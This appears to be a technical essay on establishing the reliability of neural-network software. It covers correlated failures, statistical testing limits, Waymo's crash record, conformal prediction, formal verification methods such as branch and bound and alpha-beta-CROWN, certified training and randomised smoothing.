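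In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence with 99% confidence. The programs were unreliable by aviation standards, so the result doesn't show how often better ones would fail together. According to Butler and Finelli, no experiment could show that. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably reveal none, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

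Networks trained on the same photographs can also fail together. If few of the photographs show wheelchair users at night, all the networks are likely to miss them. Using different sensors makes shared failures less likely, although heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

### What evidence from before the test can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a tester should believe after a run without failures. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without failure the chance of surviving T more is

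$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t+T)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+T}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion. A tester could start with more confidence in the program, based on the developers' methods or earlier products. But to expect a billion hours after a test of 1,000, the tester must have expected nearly a billion before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence from methods or earlier products could justify so strong a belief.

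A belief that the program contains no dangerous fault is more useful, because such a program never fails. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the consequences in 2013. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program is free of such faults, and it then runs for t hours without failing. Even under the worst assumptions about the other 10%, the chance of surviving another t hours is 97%, compared with 50% in the previous calculation. The chance that the program never fails is at least 90%. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives the fleet of a thousand aircraft about the same chance.

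A proof of correctness could justify that 90% for a short conventional program. It is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a pedestrian detector, because its makers have usually seen it make mistakes on test images.

### When errors in single frames become failures

A detector that checks ten frames of video a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it is 99.9% accurate on each frame, it gets 36 of them wrong. Most of these errors do no harm, because a car can take a majority vote over several frames instead of acting on a single one.

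If errors in different frames are independent, three of five frames are wrong in only about one in 100 million votes. With a vote every half second, that is one wrong decision in about 14,000 hours. Using 11 frames per vote lowers the rate to about 10⁻¹² per hour but introduces a delay of about a second.

Errors due to sensor noise or a passing reflection are plausibly independent from frame to frame. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that can't recognise a person in a carnival costume will probably miss that person in all of them. Suppose 99% of the wrong frames are isolated and the other 1% come in runs of 36. The accuracy per frame is still 99.9%, but once every 100 hours the car now fails to detect something for 3.6 seconds, and voting over a second of video doesn't help. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 160 feet in those 3.6 seconds.

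Combining frames also requires the software to recognise that they show the same object. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

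Errors can persist for months across a whole fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo installed new software, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said every car had the update. In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the repair had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

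### When conditions change

Every calculation so far assumes that the test conditions match those in service. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a million in dry weather and one in a hundred in snow. If snow accounts for one encounter in 100,000, the average is 1.1 misses per million encounters. If the operator expands to a city where snow accounts for 5% of encounters, the average there is about 500 per million with the same software.

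Koh, Sagawa and colleagues measured a change of this kind in *WILDS* (2021). They trained a network to recognise tumour tissue in images from three hospitals. It was right on 93% of new images from those hospitals but only 70% of images from a fourth, where staff prepared and scanned the slides differently. The task was the same, but the fourth hospital's images differed visibly in colour and staining.

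Temporary road changes are a common problem for self-driving cars. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes Waymo cars driving past closed ramps into construction sites. A road that was safe on every earlier trip can become dangerous overnight, and millions of earlier miles on it do not reveal the new danger.

Makers can limit the problem by defining a system's operating conditions (the situations in which it is meant to work) and keeping it within them. Enforcing a ban on driving in snow takes only a weather forecast, but an unusual road closure is much harder to exclude because the car has to recognise it first.

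### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives a trained network a guaranteed error level without assuming anything about how the network works. The network outputs a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of a single label. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with at least a chosen probability, 1−α.

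Engineers take n examples that played no part in training and score each by how little probability the network gave to the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as a threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the n examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the order. The chance that it falls within the first k places is at least 1−α.

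With nine examples and α = 10%, k is 9 and the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With α = 5%, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so the method can meet its guarantee only by including every possible label, which is correct but uninformative. In general, with n examples, α can't usefully go below 1/(n+1). An error level of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples, and one in a billion requires about a billion, which is nearly the same limit as in ordinary testing. The unit also matters, because an error level of 0.1% per frame still allows 36 errors an hour at ten frames a second.

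The guarantee holds on average over all images. If children make up 1% of pedestrians, a detector could leave half of them out of its sets and lose only half a percentage point of coverage. Engineers can calibrate separately for children if they have enough examples. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, because the new images no longer come from the same source. Randomised smoothing, which also relies on sampling, gives a guarantee about changes to one particular input but does not measure how often difficult inputs occur.

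Conformal prediction is still useful at moderate error levels. A car can slow down for "pedestrian or cyclist" without determining which it is, and the rest of the system can treat a set of ten labels as a sign that the network's prediction is very uncertain.

### Where service experience may be enough

Driving is a critical function, but people do it with a failure rate far above 10⁻⁹ per hour. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about one death in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. The test-time formula then gives

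$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet that drove this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock considered this impractical as a test before launch, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human one.

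Ten years later, Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

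The percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the benchmark.

The mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. If that death counts as a failure, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. In August 2026, after the period the results cover, police in Dallas described a collision in which a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither death appears to have been the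 software's fault, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, both for human drivers and for its own cars. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### How far the comparison holds up

Waymo must report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The company therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or deployed airbags. It takes the figures for human drivers from police reports in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

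The choice of benchmark matters more within individual cities. Waymo's injury rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so it accounts for most of the variation in Waymo's advantage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used federal crash records for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. It counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close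 to the company's own figure. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

Critics have questioned the comparison with the average driver because that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have modern safety equipment. The pattern of crashes also counts against the objection. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, the kind automatic braking mainly prevents. This comparison is imperfect, because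 Waymo's braking can't stop another driver from hitting its cars from behind. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but Waymo says nobody has reliable figures for how far they drive.

Running empty between trips also lowers the cars' injury rate, since an empty car has no passengers to injure. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that open airbags is just as large. Staff can also advise a car remotely when its software is uncertain, so the record reflects both the software and the people who support it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. None of the five areas gets much snow.

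Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. The school bus incidents support his point, because passing a stopped bus hardly ever causes a crash. Even a fault that persists for months may not affect the injury figures until a car hits a child. Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, so a good average over several years doesn't show that last week's update is safe. Waymo instead assesses each new version before release and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

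Independent monitoring is weak too. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate crash rates for any of Waymo's competitors. The institute's president, David Harkey, thinks the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Even with these reservations, the record is strong evidence that a system with many learned parts can injure people less often than human drivers do, within the conditions where it operates. Getting that evidence didn't require proving anything about the system's networks. But the record falls far short of showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At an assumed 20 miles an hour, three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 4.5 million hours. Showing 10⁻⁹ would take 60 billion miles without such a crash, or 300 years at Waymo's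 recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

### Human drivers and pilots are not formally verified either

For road traffic, it may be unfair to demand a proof of safety from a neural network, since new human drivers don't need one. An examiner watches them for perhaps half an hour and issues a licence. Society accepts human drivers because it knows roughly how often they crash, and it can judge driverless cars by the same measure.

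The driving test is short because examiners already know a great deal about people. A learner who can handle ten junctions will usually manage the eleventh, and will almost certainly recognise a child in a costume without having practised it. A network that passes the same test may still have failed to learn something that no examiner would think to check. People also make different mistakes. If one driver misreads a closed ramp, the next will probably notice the barrier, whereas Waymo had to recall nearly 4,000 cars because they all shared that fault.

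Pilots don't meet 10⁻⁹ either. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or very roughly one in 13 million flight hours from all causes, including pilot error. To show that a learned replacement for the crew does no worse, an airline would need almost 40 million hours without a fatal accident. That would take a thousand aircraft about 13 years at 3,000 hours a year each, with passengers on board throughout.

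The accident rate also doesn't fully measure what pilots contribute. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus over New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, so the flight doesn't appear among the fatal accidents. Crews deal with many smaller equipment failures that never become accidents, and a replacement would have to handle those too.

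## How a neural network is proved to have a property

Engineers use programs called verifiers to prove that a neural network has a property, because nobody can find a proof by reading through millions of weights. A verifier calculates limits on what the network can output, and the proof requires no hours of testing.

### The question a verifier has to settle

A verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It has to settle whether

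$$f(x) \in Y \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

The methods are easiest to follow in networks made of ReLU units (short for rectified linear units), the neurons that turn negative sums into zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. If every unit stayed on, the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and finding its highest value would be easy. It is hard because some units are on for some inputs in X and off for others.

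Here is a network with one input and two units, A and B:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = A - 2B$$

Suppose x is a sensor reading between −1 and 1, y sets the power of a heater, and the heater overheats if y goes above 0.6. The property to prove is that y is at most 0.6 for every reading. A graph would show that this is true, because y is 0 for negative readings, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so verifiers need methods that work without one.

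For image classifiers, researchers mostly try to prove a robustness property, which means that the network's answer stays the same under every change to an input up to a stated size. If x is a photograph and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, the property is

$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \ \text{ whenever } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If each number may change by up to two steps, there are more than 10^2,000 altered photographs, too many to test. As with the heater, a verifier instead bounds an output, in this case the score of the original label minus the score of a rival label. If that difference is positive over all of X for every rival, the label can't change.

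### Bounds from intervals

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. It works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| A = ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B = ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| y = A − 2B | −1 | 1 |

The highest y in the table is 1, from the highest A and the lowest B. This limit is correct, since y never exceeds 1, but it is too high to prove that y stays below 0.6. A is 1 only when x is 1, and B is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so the two can't happen together. Interval arithmetic still combines them because it treats A and B as independent, although both depend on x. In a deep network, the overestimate grows from layer to layer.

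### Bounds from straight lines

A better method keeps x in the formula and replaces each bent ReLU graph with straight lines above and below it. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the graph of A runs flat to 0 and then climbs to 1. The line joining its two ends is never below it:

$$A \le \frac{x+1}{2}$$

Because y subtracts B, an upper limit on y needs a lower limit on B. Any line through the bend with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

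$$B \ge \alpha\,(x - 0.5)$$

Together these give

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x-0.5) = (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x + 0.5 + \alpha$$

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1, it reaches 3 at x = −1, which is worse. The best choice is α = 0.25, which cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 0.75 for every reading. This bound is tighter, but still not tight enough to prove the property.

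Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the general form of the upper line. If a unit's input z can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Units that stay on or off throughout X are already linear there, so they need no such approximation. Only the other units make the bound too high.

Both methods are forms of abstract interpretation, a technique that programmers also use on ordinary code. It replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. An interval is the crudest such shape. A zonotope is more precise because it records how quantities vary together, using shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, with e₁ and e₂ for the uncertainty that each unit adds, one valid zonotope is

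$$A = \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_1, \qquad B = \tfrac{x}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{16} e_2$$

Subtracting 2B from A removes x and leaves y = 1/8 + e₁/4 − 3e₂/8, which lies between −0.5 and 0.75. The upper limit is the same as with the best straight lines. General polytopes, shapes with arbitrary flat sides, can be even more precise, but they take more computation.

No choice of lines for A and B separately can give a bound below 0.75, because the values x = 0.5, A = 0.75 and B = 0 satisfy every straight-line limit that holds for each unit on its own, even though the real A is 0.5 at that reading. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) examined how much this matters in practice. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that a large family of such methods can give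 for image classifiers. Even these bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness that existing fast verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks had failed to disprove.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit by considering a unit's inputs separately instead of only their weighted sum, and reports a substantial improvement. This method would not help with the heater, where each unit has only one input.

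### Splitting the problem

Cutting the range at x = 0 settles the question. For readings from −1 to 0, A and B are both off, so y is exactly 0. For readings from 0 to 1, A is on and equals x. B is still undecided, but a line with slope 0.5 now gives

$$y \le x - 2 \times 0.5\,(x - 0.5) = 0.5$$

The higher of the two limits is 0.5, so y never exceeds 0.6 and the heater is safe.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a limit for the whole of X, and if that limit is too high, it splits the problem and computes a limit for each part. It splits again wherever the limit is still too high. It can split the range of an input, or it can split a single unit by treating its on and off cases separately. In the example, cutting at x = 0 does both.

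Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. Interval arithmetic can also prove the property by repeatedly halving each part on which the proof fails, but it ends up with six parts instead of two. Six parts are manageable for a network with one input. With 3,072 inputs, however, halving each input's range just once would give 2^3,072 parts, so for images it usually makes more sense to split units.

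### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic and straight-line bounds are both sound, because the limit they compute is never below the true maximum. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property it accepts. Straight-line bounds alone are incomplete, because the verifier can only return "unknown" for both the true claim that y never exceeds 0.6 and the false claim that it never exceeds 0.4.

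Branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has split every undecided unit, the network is linear on each part and the bounds can be exact. For the limit of 0.4, the verifier would reach the part from 0 to 0.5, where y = x, and return x = 0.5 as a counterexample. Users can also stop the verifier early and keep the best limit found so far, which is still sound.

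Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check because it may rest on millions of cases. The rules of the annual competition for these tools, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the judges accept the other tool's claim of proof.

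Soundness also depends on how computers round numbers. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common format in neural networks, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact even though the network runs with rounding. Their new version of the standard language for verification questions lets users specify the number format. The verifier can also make rounding errors itself. Some tools, such as PyRAT from the French research agency CEA, account for rounding in their bounds. When a tool ignores rounding, a "sound" result applies to the mathematical network but not necessarily to the program on the machine.

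### Constraint solving and integer programming

The first tools to handle networks of more than a few dozen units described the network exactly and searched for a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, so that the solver could break the ReLU rule temporarily and repair it step by step.

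In the heater example, Reluplex would look for a reading between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 0.6. A simplified run goes like this:

1. Every value starts at 0. Since y is too low, the solver raises it to 0.6 and raises A to 0.6 to match.
2. A should equal ReLU(x), so the solver raises x to 0.6.
3. B should now be 0.1. Correcting it lowers y to 0.4, which is again too low.

Further corrections lead to the same conflict. Once the solver has corrected a unit five times, it splits that unit into its two cases, on and off. If A is off, y can't be positive. If A is on, the solver may have to split B as well. If B is off, y equals x, which is at most 0.5. If B is on, y equals 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5 because x is at least 0.5. Since y can't reach 0.6 in any of the three cases, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

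Delaying splits saves a lot of work because many units never need to be split. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, which often settles whether they are on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Most general-purpose solvers ran for four hours without answering simple test questions that Reluplex answered within 90 seconds. But Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

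Integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch δ for each undecided unit, which must be 0 or 1. For A, the constraints are

$$A \ge 0, \quad A \ge x, \quad A \le \delta, \quad A \le x + 1 - \delta$$

With δ = 1 they force A to equal x, and with δ = 0 they force it to be 0. An integer-programming solver first allows δ to be a fraction. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2A ≤ x + 1, which is the upper line from the previous method, so the first limit on y is again 0.75. The solver reaches this limit at δ = 0.75, but a real unit must be either on (δ = 1) or off (δ = 0), so the solver then tries the two cases separately, which amounts to cutting at x = 0.

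Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe methods that work backwards from the outputs. In the example, readings between 0.4 and 0.6 push y above 0.4, so the limit holds on the other 90% of the range. A verifier can prove such a percentage even when the property as a whole is false. In service, the limit could hold for far fewer than 90% of readings, because most might fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

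Two undecided units have four on-off patterns, but the heater network can produce only three of them because B can't be on while A is off. Each additional undecided unit doubles the maximum number of patterns, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid going through the patterns, but there is strong reason to doubt that one exists for every network, because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of research have found none. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

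Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired mistakes in Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness. The first half of the proof has to show that a solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the solution but did not rule out that writing it down might take an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the on-off pattern instead. Once the pattern is known, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly find out whether any input fits the pattern and gives a bad output.

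The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle. A 3SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true in a formula such as

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s)

Sälzer and Lange build a network that mimics the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause with "or" becomes

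$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r)$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. Its output can reach 3 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, such as q and r true and the others false. Anyone who could quickly determine whether the output ever reaches 3 could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

One detail remains, because a network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. The part that Katz and colleagues had designed to exclude fractions in fact let through every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

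$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

Proving a property is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3SAT, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights take only three values. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, however, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

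NP-completeness alone doesn't establish the claim, made against learned software, that proof tools can't handle networks of useful size. It concerns only the worst case, and chip designers routinely solve logic puzzles of this kind with millions of variables. The difficulty of a particular proof depends largely on how many units are undecided, which depends on the size of X. If the heater's sensor only gave readings between 0.6 and 1, both units would always be on, y would be 1 − x, and the proof would need no splits.

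### How alpha-beta-CROWN proves larger properties

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2021 and 2025, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. To bound the network's output, it works backward from the output, replacing each undecided unit in the last hidden layer with a line and writing that layer in terms of the one before. It repeats this until the bound is a linear formula in the network's inputs, whose highest value over a box of inputs is easy to find.

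The "alpha" in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the program can improve the slopes step by step, using the same kind of calculus that trains networks. In the heater example, it would move α towards 0.25. If it stopped at 0.2, the limit would be 0.8 instead of 0.75, which is less useful but still correct.

The "beta" solves a problem with splitting. When a verifier assumes that some unit is on, it learns a fact about the inputs, but simple bound calculations have no place for that fact. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that splitting a unit may then fail to tighten the bounds at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a cheap way to include it. Suppose two inputs p and q each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier is working on the case where a unit with input p − q is on, so p − q is at least 0. It needs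 an upper limit on q − p. Without using the fact, the limit is 2. But adding a positive multiple of p − q can only raise a quantity, so for any β of at least 0,

$$q - p \;\le\; (q - p) + \beta\,(p - q) = (1-\beta)(q-p)$$

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0, the best possible limit. Here too, a poor choice of β makes the limit weaker but not false, so the program can adjust β together with α.

Earlier branch-and-bound tools solved a full linear program for every part, which graphics processors are poorly suited to. Computing alpha and beta bounds consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which these chips do fast. Wang and colleagues report that this is up to a thousand times as fast as the older approach. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

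The order of splitting also matters, so verifiers estimate how much each possible split would lower the limit before choosing a unit. The current version, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations such as A = 0.75 at x = 0.5. It can also split nonlinear functions other than ReLU. These improvements reduce the number of cases in practice, but the worst case is still exponential.

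### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For readings between −1 and 1, this network gives exactly the same outputs as the heater network:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)\big)$$

Each of the two inner units outputs at least 0, so the outer unit receives at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore proves y ≤ 0.5 without lines or splits. Engineers who know they will need a proof can try to train a network whose weights make the proof easy.

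This is certified training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each photograph as it is. Certified training lowers a limit on the worst loss within a box of altered photographs around it, and usually computes that limit by interval arithmetic. The program tracks the centre μ and the half-width r of the range of each value. If a layer multiplies its inputs by the weights W and adds the constants b, then

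$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. This costs about as much as running the network twice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval arithmetic at the core of all the recent leading methods.

Surprisingly, the crudest bounds work best in training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) explain in *CTBENCH* that more precise bounds often produce worse networks, because the limit then changes abruptly as the weights change, which makes the network harder to train. Training doesn't need to be sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Some of the best methods therefore combine the interval limit with the loss from an attack, which is a search for the most damaging alteration within the box.

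Mao and colleagues compared the methods on the same network design. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when each pixel value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training method | Correct on original photographs | Correct and proved robust | Correct and survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | – | – |
| Attacks only | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
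| Intervals only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Intervals and attacks mixed | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The second row shows zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten photographs within 1,000 seconds each. Attacks still failed to change the network's correct answers on 72% of the photographs. For the network in the last row, the share of photographs that withstood attacks is only about three percentage points higher than the share proved robust. Much of the benefit of certified training is that it makes robustness provable, and the network trained only on attacks may well actually be more robust.

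The mixed method raises the error rate on ordinary photographs to 21.2%, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training. A maker who worries mainly about ordinary photographs would be better off with the network that nobody can verify. Accuracy falls further when the network has to withstand larger changes. With changes of eight steps instead of two, the mixed method is right on 54% of the original photographs, and the verifier proves robustness for 35%. On easy tasks, accuracy barely falls. For handwritten digits that may change by a tenth of the brightness range, one method reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and the verifier proved 98.5% of the digits robust.

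### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use randomised smoothing to build a new classifier around any existing one, without analysing the network's weights. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. This large sample approximates the theoretical vote over all possible noise.

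If a large majority of noisy copies get the same label, a small change to the image can't overturn the vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, p_A a lower limit on the share of the winning label, and p_B an upper limit on the share of any other. The smoothed classifier's answer is certain to stay the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

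Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance from the center of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50% and about 1.98 for 97.6%. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 for black to 1 for white.

Suppose the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign", with σ = 0.25. Chance may have made the sample look better than it should, but with 99.9% confidence the true share is at least 97.6%. That leaves at most 2.4% for any other label, so

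$$R = 0.125 \times (1.98 + 1.98) \approx 0.5$$

A change of this size could move one pixel value halfway from black to white, or 1,000 pixel values each by about four steps out of 255.

The proof considers the worst network that would still give the observed share. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the network that loses most votes is one whose boundary between labels is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Even for that network, a shift of distance d leaves the winning label with a share of

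$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, this falls to 50% when d reaches 1.98 × 0.25, or about 0.5, which agrees with the formula for R. The calculation assumes nothing about the network, so it works for a network of any size that can be run enough times. Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other method of certifying robustness worked on it. For changes up to 0.5, they certified 49% of the test images as correctly and robustly classified. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. For changes up to 3, the figures fell to 12% and 44%, because resisting larger changes requires more noise, which hides more of the picture.

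The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, because nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. That rate is high compared with the failure rates for aircraft, but raising the confidence reduces the certified size only slightly. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label and σ is 0.25, the certified size is 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. It is still 0.88 when the chance of a false certificate is reduced to one in a billion. Road testers can't raise confidence this easily, because they have to wait for rare situations to occur, whereas a computer can generate as many noisy copies as necessary.

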